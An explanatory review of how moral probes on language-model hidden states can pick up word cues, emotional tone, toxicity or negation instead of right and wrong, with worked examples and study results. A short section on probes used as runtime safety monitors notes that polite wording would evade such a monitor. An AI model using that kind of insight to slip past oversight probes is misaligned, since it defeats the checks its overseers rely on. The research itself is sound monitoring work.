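# Sentiment, toxicity and word cues in probes for moral concepts

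## What a moral probe is and what it can mistake for morality

A moral probe is a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to tell whether a text describes something right or wrong. To build one, researchers leave the model unchanged, run labelled texts through it, and search the numbers it computes for a pattern that matches the labels. If the pattern also sorts new texts correctly, they usually conclude that the model represents right and wrong in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

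That conclusion may not follow, because people mostly describe wrong acts in unpleasant, hostile or negated language, and a language model's internal activity also varies with those properties. A probe can therefore score well by responding to that kind of language.

### Hidden states, probes and directions

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called the hidden state. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, has 16 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, while Meta's Llama-2-7B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers. To get a single vector per text, researchers either take the hidden state of the last token or average the hidden states of all tokens.

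The usual probe is a logistic regression. It gives every number in the hidden state h a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and a constant c, and turns the sum into a probability:

p(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c))

Here w is the list of weights and w·h is the weighted sum. Fitting means adjusting w and c in small steps until the probabilities match the training labels as closely as possible. The probe then labels a text "wrong" if its probability is above one half. Researchers keep the classifier this simple because a linear probe tests for explicit information, as *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, whereas a more powerful classifier might work out the property itself from other information in the hidden states.

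The weights form a vector of the same length as the hidden state, so they also define a direction in the space of hidden states along which, on this account, the property varies. A direction can also be found with less computation by subtracting the average hidden state of the permissible texts from the average hidden state of the wrong texts. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared this difference-in-means direction with logistic regression on true and false statements. It generalised about as well, and altering hidden states along it had more effect on the model's answers. The two methods can also give nearly the same direction. For sentiment in the first layer of the small model GPT-2, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, measured a cosine of 0.99 between the two directions, where 1 means the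 same direction and 0 a right angle.

Researchers judge a probe by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct classifications on texts they set aside before fitting. If the texts come in matched pairs, both halves of a pair have to stay on the same side of the split, so that the probe isn't fitted on one half and tested on the other. A probe that has merely memorised its training texts should score poorly on the held-out texts (control tasks, which use random labels, measure how much it could memorise). But a probe that relies on a property correlated with the moral labels can still score well, because the held-out texts normally come from the same source and have the same correlation.

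### What word counts alone achieve

A bag-of-words classifier provides a baseline for judging a probe's accuracy. It uses only the words in a text, not their order, so "the guard robbed the prisoner" and "the prisoner robbed the guard" are identical to it. Most versions use TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) weighting, which multiplies each word's count in the text by the logarithm of the ratio of all texts to texts containing the word. A word like "the", which occurs everywhere, drops to about zero, while "robbed" keeps a high value. A logistic regression on these values involves no language model. Its accuracy on a dataset is the lexical floor, which a probe on hidden states has to beat before its score can show what the model adds to the words.

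A probe can get a perfect score and still fail this test. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) fitted a probe to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to tell moral questions that appeal to a rule from those that appeal to consequences. The probe classified every held-out benchmark question correctly, but so did a TF-IDF classifier, because the questions followed two fixed templates. Shi then wrote 32 new items in fresh wording. TF-IDF on single words got 16 right, which is chance. The probe got 19, only three more, and a hand-made list of keywords got 24.

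### Moral relevance and moral valence

Moral relevance is whether a text concerns morality at all, and moral valence is whether the conduct it describes is right or wrong. Returning a lost wallet and keeping it are equally relevant to morality but have opposite valence. In *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020) treated relevance and valence as separate steps when they used word vectors from older language software to trace two centuries of attitudes to slavery and democracy.

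Many studies of "moral" representations measure only moral relevance. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained a standard moral probe on 240 pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Greeting someone is morally neutral, not the right act that contrasts with betrayal. The paper says that such a probe shows how soon morally loaded words become separable from neutral ones, but not how the model encodes valence. The paper tests valence with other pairs, in which someone lies to their parents either to protect a younger brother or to humiliate him.

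A follow-up paper, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), calls the detection of moral content "a low bar". It fits six probes, one for each category of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty and so on. Each probe still contrasts moral sentences with neutral ones. The six probe directions share a component, and the study could not rule out that this component is emotional charge in general.

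Other directions with "moral" in their name measure neither property. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) takes the average hidden state for scenarios about one foundation and subtracts the average for the other foundations or for breaches of mere convention. A high score on the resulting care direction indicates that a scenario is about care rather than, say, loyalty, but not whether anyone behaved well or badly. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) reviews earlier work and finds that most studies call a model component moral because it differs between moral and immoral inputs, or between moral and neutral ones, or because altering it changes the model's answer to a moral question.

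Relevance probes and valence probes are open to different errors. A relevance probe can succeed by detecting emotional charge, whether positive or negative. Xie and colleagues, for example, chose their "morally irrelevant" words from those that people had rated as neither pleasant nor unpleasant, so a classifier could separate them from the morally relevant words by distinguishing neutral words from emotionally charged ones. A valence probe has to tell positive from negative, which it can do by detecting unpleasantness. Even a probe trained on opposites may rely on a feature that marks only the subject matter. When *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced a sentiment probe back to its inputs, the most informative feature responded almost identically to positive and negative prompts.

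### Four properties that go along with wrongness

A confound is a property that correlates with the label in the data and that a probe can detect instead. For moral valence, the four obvious candidates are moral vocabulary, emotional tone, toxicity and negation. Toxicity means rude, hateful or threatening language, whatever conduct it describes. Any of the four can appear in a description of acceptable conduct and be missing from a description of wrongdoing.

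| Confound | Wrong act without it | Permissible act with it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral vocabulary | The clerk moved the widow's savings into an account of his own. | The class spent the morning on betrayal, theft and cruelty in *Macbeth*. |
| Emotional tone | She thanked her host for a lovely evening and went home happy with his late wife's ring in her purse. | The surgeon sawed through the crushed leg while the patient wept. |
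| Toxicity | We are pleased to confirm that the fire exits will remain locked during the concert. | Get your hand off that stove, you idiot! |
| Negation | He left the injured cyclist in the road. | He did not leave the injured cyclist in the road. |

Sentences like these are easy to invent but rare in probe training datasets. The properties also overlap, since an insult is both toxic and unpleasant.

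Xie and colleagues scored some 12,000 English words for moral polarity and compared the scores with people's ratings of how pleasant each word is. The correlation was 0.43, and 0.38 in a smaller collection of texts. The match is well short of perfect because some words, such as their example "dessert", are pleasant but morally neutral. The correlation can easily be much higher in a set of sentences written to illustrate right and wrong, if the writers use harsh words whenever they describe a wrong act. Negation is a known problem in a neighbouring task, where a classifier must decide whether one sentence contradicts another. In datasets for that task, negation often occurs with the label "contradicts", and *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) uses it as a standard example of a spurious cue.

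### How a correlated property enters a direction

A small model shows the mechanism exactly. Suppose that the hidden state of a text is

h = y·a + s·b + noise

The label y is +1 for a wrong act and −1 for a permissible one. The tone s is +1 if the text is unpleasant and −1 if it is pleasant. The vector a is the direction along which hidden states vary with wrongness, and b is the direction along which they vary with tone. The noise averages to zero whatever the label. Both y and s are +1 for half the texts, so the correlation ρ between label and tone is the average of y·s.

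Now take the mean hidden state of the wrong texts. The label is +1 in all of them, which contributes a. Their average tone is ρ, which contributes ρb. The mean is therefore a + ρb. By the same reasoning the permissible texts have the mean −a − ρb, and the difference in means is

(a + ρb) − (−a − ρb) = 2(a + ρb)

So the direction contains tone in proportion to tone's correlation with the label. More data will not help, because the derivation does not depend on the number of texts.

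In a severe example, a and b are at right angles, a has length 1, b has length 2, ρ is 0.8 and there is no noise. Tone then agrees with the label in (1 + 0.8)/2 = 90% of texts. The probe scores a text by the dot product of its hidden state with a + 0.8b (the factor of 2 doesn't affect the classification). Wrongness contributes y·1 to the score and tone contributes s·0.8·2² = 3.2s, so the score is y + 3.2s. A positive score means "wrong".

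| Text | Share of texts | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, unpleasant | 45% | +4.2 | wrong (correct) |
| Permissible, pleasant | 45% | −4.2 | permissible (correct) |
| Wrong, pleasant | 5% | −2.2 | permissible (error) |
| Permissible, unpleasant | 5% | +2.2 | wrong (error) |

The probe scores 90% but misclassifies every text whose tone and label disagree. Its outputs therefore follow tone, although its direction also contains the moral component a.

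The probe misclassifies the texts where tone and label disagree whenever ρ times the squared length of b exceeds the squared length of a. In this example, that happens when ρ exceeds 0.25, which means that tone agrees with the label in more than 62.5% of texts. Beyond that point, the probe's accuracy equals the rate of agreement, so a stronger confound gives the faulty probe a higher score. If tone and label agreed 99% of the time, its accuracy would be 99%. The lengths matter as much as the correlation. If a and b were equally long, the score would be y + 0.8s and the probe would classify every text correctly. But accuracy on the original data doesn't show how long either vector is.

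Real models show the same contamination. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) planted a topic confound in training data for ten concepts, none of them specifically moral. One training set had a natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the examples in the other came from a single topic. A direction computed from averages on the skewed set had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. (The similar cosine of 0.85 with tone in the worked example is a coincidence, as the two set-ups differ.) They then added each direction to the model's hidden states while it generated text, to push the text towards the concept. The skewed direction scored 46% lower at this than the balanced one. Subtracting its topic component, a simple form of erasure, fully restored the score.

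If the data are balanced so that tone and label are uncorrelated, ρ is zero and the formula's difference in means is 2a, with no contribution from tone. Shi's dataset balances two other properties in the same way, crossing the way a question is framed with the verdict, permissive or prohibitive, in equal numbers. The resulting framing direction correlated at 0.90 with framing and at 0.03 with the verdict. But even with balanced training data, an unpleasant text still shifts the score along a when a and b are not at right angles.

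### When logistic regression discounts the confound, and when it does not

A difference in means picks up every feature whose average differs between the two classes. Logistic regression is trained to reduce classification errors, which can keep it from relying on tone. In the noise-free example, putting weight only on a classifies every text correctly, including the 10% where a and b disagree. Any weight on b would move those texts closer to the boundary. When a flat boundary can separate the data, logistic regression without further constraints converges to the one with the widest margin, which here gives tone no weight.

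This depends on wrongness being cleanly readable. Marks and Tegmark describe a correction to the difference in means that makes the dependence easy to calculate: it reduces the weight of directions along which texts with the same label vary a lot. Add noise of variance v in every direction to the worked example, and the corrected score is, apart from the noise,

y/v + 3.2s/(v + 1.44)

With little noise, the first term dominates and tone has little effect. Once v exceeds about 0.65 (a standard deviation of 0.8 times the length of a), the second term is larger and the disagreeing texts fall on the wrong side on average. Logistic regression behaves similarly, though it doesn't follow this exact formula. When the moral signal is faint, tone is evidence about the label in these data, so a classifier built to maximise accuracy should use it.

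A probe can rely on tone even when the moral signal is perfectly readable. Kumar and colleagues proved that a widest-margin classifier will use a correlated feature if that feature separates the texts nearest the boundary, even when the right features alone give 100% accuracy. Suppose that all the borderline wrongs in a dataset, such as white lies and small slights, are described in unpleasant language, that the borderline permissible acts are described in pleasant language, and that the only politely described wrongs are flagrant ones such as embezzlement. Giving tone some weight then widens the margin for the borderline texts, and the flagrant cases are far enough from the boundary to stay correctly classified. The trained probe therefore relies partly on tone, though it makes no errors on the training data.

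A small training set can also let a probe rely on tone. Each of Reblitz-Richardson's six probes was trained on 64 sentences in 2,048 dimensions. With so many more dimensions than sentences, a linear probe can fit almost any assignment of labels. If tone agreed with the label in 90% of the sentences, about six would disagree, and a probe could classify those six correctly from quirks of their hidden states while still relying mostly on tone. At the same rate, a set with only ten texts labelled wrong has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of including none that are pleasantly told.

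Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, is the usual cure for such accidents, and it has a cost here. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, worked out the weight that a penalised linear regression gives to each of the main directions of variation in the data:

weight = covariance with the label / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n the number of examples. With no penalty, a direction along which hidden states barely vary can get an enormous weight from a chance covariance. In their test on Llama-2-7B, a probe for people's birth years without any penalty predicted the years best, yet swapping its direction between two people left the model's answers as they were. A penalised probe predicted less well and did move the answers. But as the penalty grows, the weights approach the plain covariance with the label, and in the example above this covariance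 is a + ρb. A strong penalty thus removes the noise and brings the confound back in.

### What is at stake in monitoring

Probes began as a way to study models, but developers now also use them to monitor models while they run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's models, describes this shift to active safety monitoring and gives lower compute use as one reason. A probe reuses hidden states that the model has already computed, while a text classifier would have to process the whole output again.

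A monitor built like the 90% probe would miss polite wrongdoing and flag unpleasant but innocent text. Its accuracy would also be a poor measure of its usefulness. Suppose that 10 texts in 10,000 describe wrongdoing and that tone matches wrongness as often as before. The monitor would catch nine of the ten, but it would also flag 999 innocent texts. It would miss the politely worded one, and anyone trying to evade it could write politely.

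Examples are also scarcest in monitoring. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes for spam and dishonesty on one to ten positive cases, assuming that a model that rarely misbehaves will provide few cases to learn from. Adding many ordinary examples helped. For a moral probe, these would include some texts that are unpleasant but innocent, though no wrongdoing in polite language. The researchers also had a language model write extra positive cases. Doubling the number of positive cases improved the probes, but multiplying it by ten or twenty made them worse, apparently because the probes had begun to respond to another confound, the style of the generated texts.

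Probes for harmful intent already make this kind of error. The 2026 paper *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* examined probe scores token by token and found that a few alarming terms accounted for much of the score in standard probes. These probes could not distinguish players discussing strategy inside a game from people who meant harm.

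## Morally loaded words

Vocabulary is the easiest of the four confounds to measure, because the lexical floor quantifies it. Two moral datasets from 2020 included tests of how much the words alone reveal about the label, and a 2026 study of OLMo-2 1B made a similar comparison for probes.

### Word baselines in ETHICS and Moral Stories

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples with moral labels. In its commonsense part, a model has to predict whether the narrator of a scenario clearly should not have acted as described. The simplest model tested averages the GloVe vectors of the words in a scenario. GloVe assigns each word one fixed list of numbers, computed from the words that appear near it in a huge body of text, so words with similar uses have similar vectors. Averaging discards word order,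 as a bag of words does, but it can treat an unfamiliar word like a familiar one with similar uses, which a bag of words can't.

Guessing gives 50% on the commonsense task. Word averaging, which ignores word order, reached 62.9%, and BERT-base, a small language model fine-tuned (trained further) on the scenarios, reached 86.5%. Word averaging therefore achieved about a third of BERT-base's gain over guessing.

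The researchers also made a harder test set by adversarial filtration, which is meant to reduce spurious cues. Word averaging scored 44.0% on it and BERT-base 48.7%, both below chance. The word associations that helped on the ordinary test set apparently led to wrong answers here. GPT-3, which saw only a few examples in its prompt and so had little chance to learn the dataset's patterns, dropped much less, from 73.3% to 66.0%. These drops probably exaggerate the role of word associations, since filtration favours scenarios that are hard for models for any reason.

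Word averaging got its highest score, 67.9%, on the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, where the task is to pick which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in them. The label is emotional tone, so a "moral" probe fitted to these data would be a tone probe by design. Hendrycks and colleagues describe even the commonsense task as a difficult variation of sentiment prediction, in which the model must predict whether people would react positively or negatively.

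Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) tried to keep charged words out of *Moral Stories*. Each of the 12,000 stories has a norm, a situation, an intention and two actions, one that respects the norm and one that breaks it, with a consequence for each. They told the crowdworkers who wrote the stories to avoid words like "praised", "assaulted" and "steal" in the actions. In one story, James either keeps his border collie on her leash for an hour's walk or lets her off it to run around. Letting her off breaks the norm but sounds, if anything, more cheerful than keeping her on the leash.

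They then fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large to tell moral from immoral actions, splitting the stories into training and test sets in three ways. One split put the stories with the most unusual norms in the test set and did not control for vocabulary. For the lexical-bias split, they listed 100 words that occur mostly in moral or mostly in immoral actions, and tested on the stories that contained the fewest. Training stories had 2.63 of these words on average, and test stories had none. For the minimal-pairs split, they tested on the stories whose two actions differed by the fewest edits.

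| What the model saw | Unusual norms | Lexical-bias split | Minimal-pairs split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Action and norm | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Action, norm, situation and intention | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| All of these and the consequence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When given only the action, the model scored five points lower on stories without the 100 words than on stories with unusual norms. The remaining 0.79 still includes word effects, because thousands of other words stayed in the stories and many of them may be slightly associated with one label. When the model was also given the norm, the situation and the intention, the difference shrank to one point, so the model relied less on vocabulary when it had better information.

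Sentiment is another explanation for the accuracy in the bottom row. Accuracy was 98–99% even when the consequence was the only background the model was given. The writers had given moral actions happy consequences and immoral actions unhappy ones, so the model could solve the task by predicting sentiment, as Emelin and colleagues note. The instruction to avoid charged words covered only the actions, so the consequences could still carry emotional tone.

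Later models do well on both datasets. Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.0% on Moral Stories in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025). In *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored 94.6% on ETHICS and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 93.7%, both with a plain prompt without examples. These scores don't show how much the models rely on vocabulary. Rewording the input is more informative. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), surface edits to everyday dilemmas had little effect on the verdicts of instruction-tuned models, whereas changing the point of view or the structure of the prompt systematically shifted the blame. The verdicts evidently don't depend on particular words. A probe's output still might, because the probe can pick up any word that correlates with its training labels, including words that have little effect on the model's own verdicts.

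### Two sets of moral sentence pairs

Reblitz-Richardson directly measured how vocabulary affects probes. Ai2 has published 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, saved every 1,000 training steps from the untrained model to step 36,000, when the model had processed about 76 billion tokens. Reblitz-Richardson fitted a linear probe to each of the 16 layers at every checkpoint, using the average hidden state of each sentence, to track when a property becomes readable during training.

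The standard moral set has 240 sentence pairs in which a morally loaded word replaces a neutral one, such as "betrayed" for "greeted". Reblitz-Richardson explains in the follow-up paper that they come from a pool of 1,200 pairs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated from hand-written examples. Automatic checks compared the length and meaning of the two sentences in each pair, and a language model screened the neutral sentences. Two comparison sets have 210 pairs each. One contrasts positive and negative sentiment, such as "excellent food" and "terrible food", and the other contrasts grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, such as "She handed the finished report" and "She handed finished the report".

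A probe can solve the standard pairs by learning which words are morally loaded. Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote a compositional set of 200 pairs, in which the verb stays the same and the moral label depends on one or two milder words elsewhere in the sentence. The set has 50 pairs for each of four kinds of change.

| What changes | Sentence labelled moral | Replacement in the sentence labelled immoral | Lexical floor |
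|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | She lied to her parents to *protect* her younger brother. | humiliate | 0.64 |
| Target | He gave the last loaf of bread to the *hungry* stranger. | wealthy | 0.59 |
| Consequence | He kept the secret about the surprise to keep his sister *safe*. | hurt | 0.61 |
| Role | The judge accepted the gift to free the *innocent* prisoner. | guilty | 0.57 |

Every pair had to pass five checks. The two sentences could differ in length by at most two words, and each had to be 8 to 20 words long. They had to share at least 60% of their content words. Neither could contain any of 47 strongly charged words such as "murder" or "stole", and no sentence could occur twice. The overlap rule was the hardest to meet, because a contrast that depends on several words tends to require changing several words. It took about five rounds of rewriting.

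### How high the lexical floors are

Reblitz-Richardson computed the floors with a TF-IDF classifier on single words, keeping both halves of each pair on the same side of the split. Reblitz-Richardson also subtracted any accuracy below 0.5 from 1, so 0.4 became 0.6, because a classifier that is reliably wrong has also found a connection between words and labels. The floor was 0.86 for the standard moral pairs, 0.80 for sentiment, 0.63 for the compositional pairs and 0.59 for grammar.

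The floors also show how often the same words recur. If the classifier has never met the words that distinguish the two halves of a test pair, both halves look identical to it. It gives them the same label and gets exactly one right. Such pairs contribute an accuracy of 50%, and all other pairs contribute at most 100%. If k is the share of pairs with a distinguishing word that the classifier already knows, then

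accuracy ≤ k + (1 − k)/2 = (1 + k)/2

A floor of 0.86 therefore requires k to be at least 0.72. This means that for at least 72% of the standard pairs, the classifier had already been exposed to a distinguishing word in another pair. The corresponding minimum for the compositional set is 26%.

| Sentence pairs | Lexical floor | Step at which the probe reaches 0.70 | Accuracy at that step | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
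|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard moral | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Compositional moral | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Grammar | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The accuracies in this table are averages over all 16 layers. For the compositional pairs, they are also averages over four different splits into training and test pairs. Two of the splits reached 0.70 at step 4,000 and the other two at step 7,000.

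The higher a dataset's lexical floor, the earlier its probe reached 0.70. (With four datasets, a perfect match in order would happen by chance once in 24 times.) Reblitz-Richardson accepts that the timing therefore can't separate moral encoding from the ease of telling the words apart, even though the table appears to show the model learning about morality almost immediately, before grammar. The case for word cues is stronger because the standard moral probe scored only 0.76 at the crossing point, step 1,000, ten points below what word counts achieve without any language model. Even on the untrained model, whose weights are random, this kind of probe scored about 0.59, presumably because random weights still turn different words into different vectors.

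By step 36,000, every probe had passed its floor. The standard moral probe had the smallest lead, ten points, but its floor of 0.86 left little room for improvement, and it removed about 70% of the word classifier's errors. The compositional probe led by 14 points but removed less than 40% of the errors. Which probe gained more from the hidden states therefore depends on whether the gain is measured in points or as a share of errors removed. A comparison of accuracy alone would have put the standard probe far ahead.

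A perfect score on a small test set may also overstate a probe's accuracy. Separate probes for the six moral foundations all reached 100% at their best layer by step 3,000, but each was tested on only 16 sentences. Reblitz-Richardson calculates in the follow-up that 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%, which is below the floor of 86% for the whole set.

Changing the comparison sentences can remove the contrast between moral and neutral words. Yu and colleagues compared moral foundations with each other, so both sides contain moral vocabulary. But scenarios about care still use different words from scenarios about loyalty, so the team also tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled, which at least do not repeat the wording of the original scenarios. The prompt can also supply a cue. In the pairs used by Liga and colleagues, the moral sentences end in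 "is morally" and most of the neutral ones end in phrases like "is typically".

Since accuracy on the standard pairs hardly changed after step 4,000, Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much noise a probe tolerates, defined as the smallest amount of random noise in the hidden states of the test sentences that pushes accuracy below 0.6. Averaged over layers, this amount fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. Most of the drop reflected the scale of the hidden states, whose values are about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones, so the same noise disturbs an early layer far more. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer to the same typical size, noise tolerance was nearly flat, at 13.8 and 15.0. Even after this correction, fine-tuning an early checkpoint on repeated statements like "Stealing is wrong" made the probe less tolerant of noise than fine-tuning on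 fables and fairy tales, at almost equal accuracy, though the 95% confidence interval for the difference only just excludes zero (0.01 to 0.91). Noise tolerance can't show whether a probe relies on words, because a probe that detects vocabulary may tolerate as much noise as one that detects wrongness.

### Transfer to a new kind of pair

The main evidence that the probe recognizes more than words is a leave-one-construction-out test on the finished model, which had processed about 2.2 trillion tokens. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three of the four kinds of compositional pair, for example motive, target and consequence, and tested it on the fourth. Across the four possible splits, accuracy averaged 0.848 and ranged from 0.80 to 0.91. A bag-of-words classifier scored 0.598 on the same test. With all four kinds in the training data, the probe did only slightly better, reaching 0.858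 at its best layer. The 0.77 in the table is lower because it is an average over all layers of a much earlier checkpoint.

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model "reads moral valence from context". The result does rule out that the probe has merely learned a list of words, since the four kinds of pair share few distinguishing words, and a weight for "humiliate" does not help classify a pair that differs by "guilty". But "protect" occurs in published examples of both the motive and the role pairs, and by the same bound as before, a score of 0.598 means that the word classifier had learned a weight for a distinguishing word in at least a fifth of the test pairs.

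The 25-point lead over the bag-of-words classifier is weak evidence, however, because that classifier has no weights for words it hasn't seen. On a new kind of pair, its score has to fall towards 50%, whatever the words mean. The word-averaging model from ETHICS would be a fairer baseline, since GloVe vectors, like hidden states, contain information about which words are similar. After training on "protect" and "humiliate", it could apply some of what it learned to "safe" and "hurt" without using the context. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 0.848 comes from the meanings of single words and how much from the way they combine.

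Reblitz-Richardson considers the role pairs decisive because both sentences in a pair contain the same components. These pairs have the lowest lexical floor, 0.57, yet a probe reached 0.85 on them after training on other role pairs and 0.81 after training only on the other three kinds of pair. But the two role pairs printed in the paper don't exchange roles. One replaces "innocent" with "guilty". In the other, a senator's amendment either protects whistleblowers from retaliation or exposes them to it. A pair like "She hurt the thief to save the child" and "She hurt the child to save the thief" would be a stricter test. Both sentences contain exactly the same words, so any average of fixed word vectors would be identical.

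### Whether emotional tone could explain the transfer

Emotional tone may be what carries over from one kind of pair to another. "Protect", "safe", "innocent" and "welcome" are pleasant words, and "humiliate", "hurt", "guilty" and "unwelcome" are unpleasant. In the published motive, consequence and role pairs, the pleasant word is in the sentence labelled moral, so a probe that had learned only to separate pleasant from unpleasant would transfer well between them.

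The ban on 47 charged words does little to prevent this, because it covers only the strongest terms. Some of the permitted words are not morally neutral even by themselves. One of them, "protect", is in the second Moral Foundations Dictionary, a word list for detecting moral language. In *MoVa* (2025), a classifier built on that dictionary gave "protect" one of its five highest weights for the foundation of authority.

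The target pairs are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, in which the probe adds up the tone of individual words. "Hungry" is a less pleasant word than "wealthy", yet the sentence about the hungry stranger has the moral label. In the other published target pair, a woman offers her coat to either a shivering child or a bored heir, and "shivering" is hardly more pleasant than "bored". A probe that worked this way should do badly on pairs like these. But all four transfer results were at least 0.80, so the probe must have done well on the target pairs too. If most of them resemble the published ones, the tone of single words can't explain the transfer. The tone of the whole sentence still could, because a sentence about feeding a hungry stranger is more heart-warming than one about feeding a wealthy stranger.

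The labels in the published pairs are also open to doubt. Giving the last loaf of bread to a wealthy stranger may be odd, but it is hardly wrong, and neither is offering a coat to a bored heir. A judge who accepts a gift to free a prisoner has arguably taken a bribe, even if the prisoner is innocent. A probe that reproduces these labels may be detecting kindness, need or a happy outcome, which often accompany right conduct but are not the same as it.

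The training history gives some support to the idea that transfer depends on tone. Transfer accuracy was 0.55 in the untrained model and 0.67 at step 2,000, the same step at which the sentiment probe passed 0.70. So transfer began to work at about the time pleasant and unpleasant adjectives became separable. Transfer accuracy then rose more slowly, to 0.78 at step 5,000 and about 0.82 at step 9,000, whereas the sentiment probe reached its final level almost immediately. The slower rise suggests that transfer also depends on something that takes longer to learn, which could be moral content or tone that only the context makes clear.

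A more direct test would be to fit a probe to the study's 210 sentiment pairs and use it to classify the 200 compositional ones. A score near 0.85 would mean that tone is enough to explain the result, while a score near 0.5 would mean that the tone of adjectives does not explain it. In the follow-up on moral foundations, Reblitz-Richardson proposes a related control with emotionally charged but non-moral sentences, but does not run it.

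### Three controls that the study left out

Reblitz-Richardson also describes three standard controls for word effects but runs none of them. The first, a leave-lexeme-out split, removes every pair containing a given word, such as "betray", from the training data and tests the probe on those pairs. Reblitz-Richardson argues that the transfer result makes this split unnecessary. That is fair for the compositional pairs, where the transfer test already replaces most of the distinguishing words, but not for the standard pairs, whose floor of 0.86 depends on recurring words. If neither distinguishing word in a test pair had occurred in training, a bag-of-words classifier would score 50%, and any probe accuracy above that would come from something other than word identity.

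Paraphrase transfer tests whether the probe still works on test sentences reworded without changing their moral content. Reblitz-Richardson leaves this for future work. Shi ran a related check with a test set of new phrasings, which included conflict pairs where the rule-based and consequence-based framings predict opposite labels. The compositional probe's training and test sentences all come from one author and passed the same five checks, so they may share patterns of phrasing that other people's sentences lack.

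An adversarial lexical swap breaks the link between a surface feature and the label. The paper's examples are sentence length, the position of the loaded word and the presence of certain function words. The same method works for tone, with pairs in which the pleasant word belongs to the wrong act, such as "She lied to her parents to *delight* the swindler" and "She lied to her parents to *thwart* the swindler". Any feature that correlates with the label in all four kinds of pair will pass the transfer test as easily as moral content does, so the transfer result does not cover this control, contrary to what Reblitz-Richardson argues.

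## Emotional tone

The probe for the OLMo pairs may have worked by detecting how pleasant each sentence was overall. This explanation requires language models to represent tone strongly and in a form that a linear probe can read, and studies from 2023 to 2026 show that they do. Researchers also built one well-known "moral direction" largely from very pleasant and very unpleasant verbs.

Most of this work uses "sentiment" or "valence" for emotional tone. Sentiment can also mean an opinion, which need not match the tone, since a cheerful tweet may oppose a politician. Burnham (2024), in *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, asked GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B to label tweets for sentiment, emotional valence and opinion in separate prompts. The sentiment labels agreed much better with the valence labels than with the opinion labels, so "sentiment" and "valence" can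 usually be used interchangeably. The distinction between tone and opinion still matters for moral probes, because moral condemnation is an opinion that people can express in any tone.

### A single direction for sentiment

Tigges and colleagues looked for sentiment in two families of small models, GPT-2 and Pythia, using templated film reviews. Each review contained an adjective and a verb that were both positive ("incredible", "enjoyed") or both negative ("horrible", "hated"). One of their five methods sorted the hidden states of 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives into two clusters without using labels, then took the line between the cluster centres as the sentiment direction. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.79 with the one from logistic regression, which uses labels, so the difference in tone was large enough for a clustering algorithm to find without them.

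The directions also predicted tone in ordinary web text. GPT-4's labels matched the predicted tone for 78% to 89% of the tokens with the most extreme values, depending on the method. Context also affects the value. In 27 examples of negation, such as "You never fail", the value at the negated word usually switched between positive and negative from the first layer to the tenth.

To test whether a model uses such a direction, the team took pairs of real review phrases with opposite sentiment and swapped only the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction. With the best direction, the swap flipped the answer of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model in 53.5% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. Removing the sentiment direction eliminated 76% of the above-chance accuracy in classifying reviews. A model that started at 100%, where chance is 50%, would fall to 62%.

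Removing the direction only at commas caused nearly half of that loss, reducing above-chance accuracy by 36%, even though a comma has no tone of its own. The models combine the sentiment of earlier words at neutral tokens such as commas, full stops and names, and later layers use it from there. This matters for moral probes because many of them use only the hidden state of the last token, which is often a full stop. Excluding the charged words from an average over tokens wouldn't keep tone out of the probe's input either.

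### Emotions in newer models

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) later computed a vector for each of 171 emotions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels one of these emotions, with 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics. They averaged the hidden states of each story from the 50th token onwards, then averaged over all stories about one emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. They then removed the main directions along which hidden states vary in emotionally neutral dialogues.

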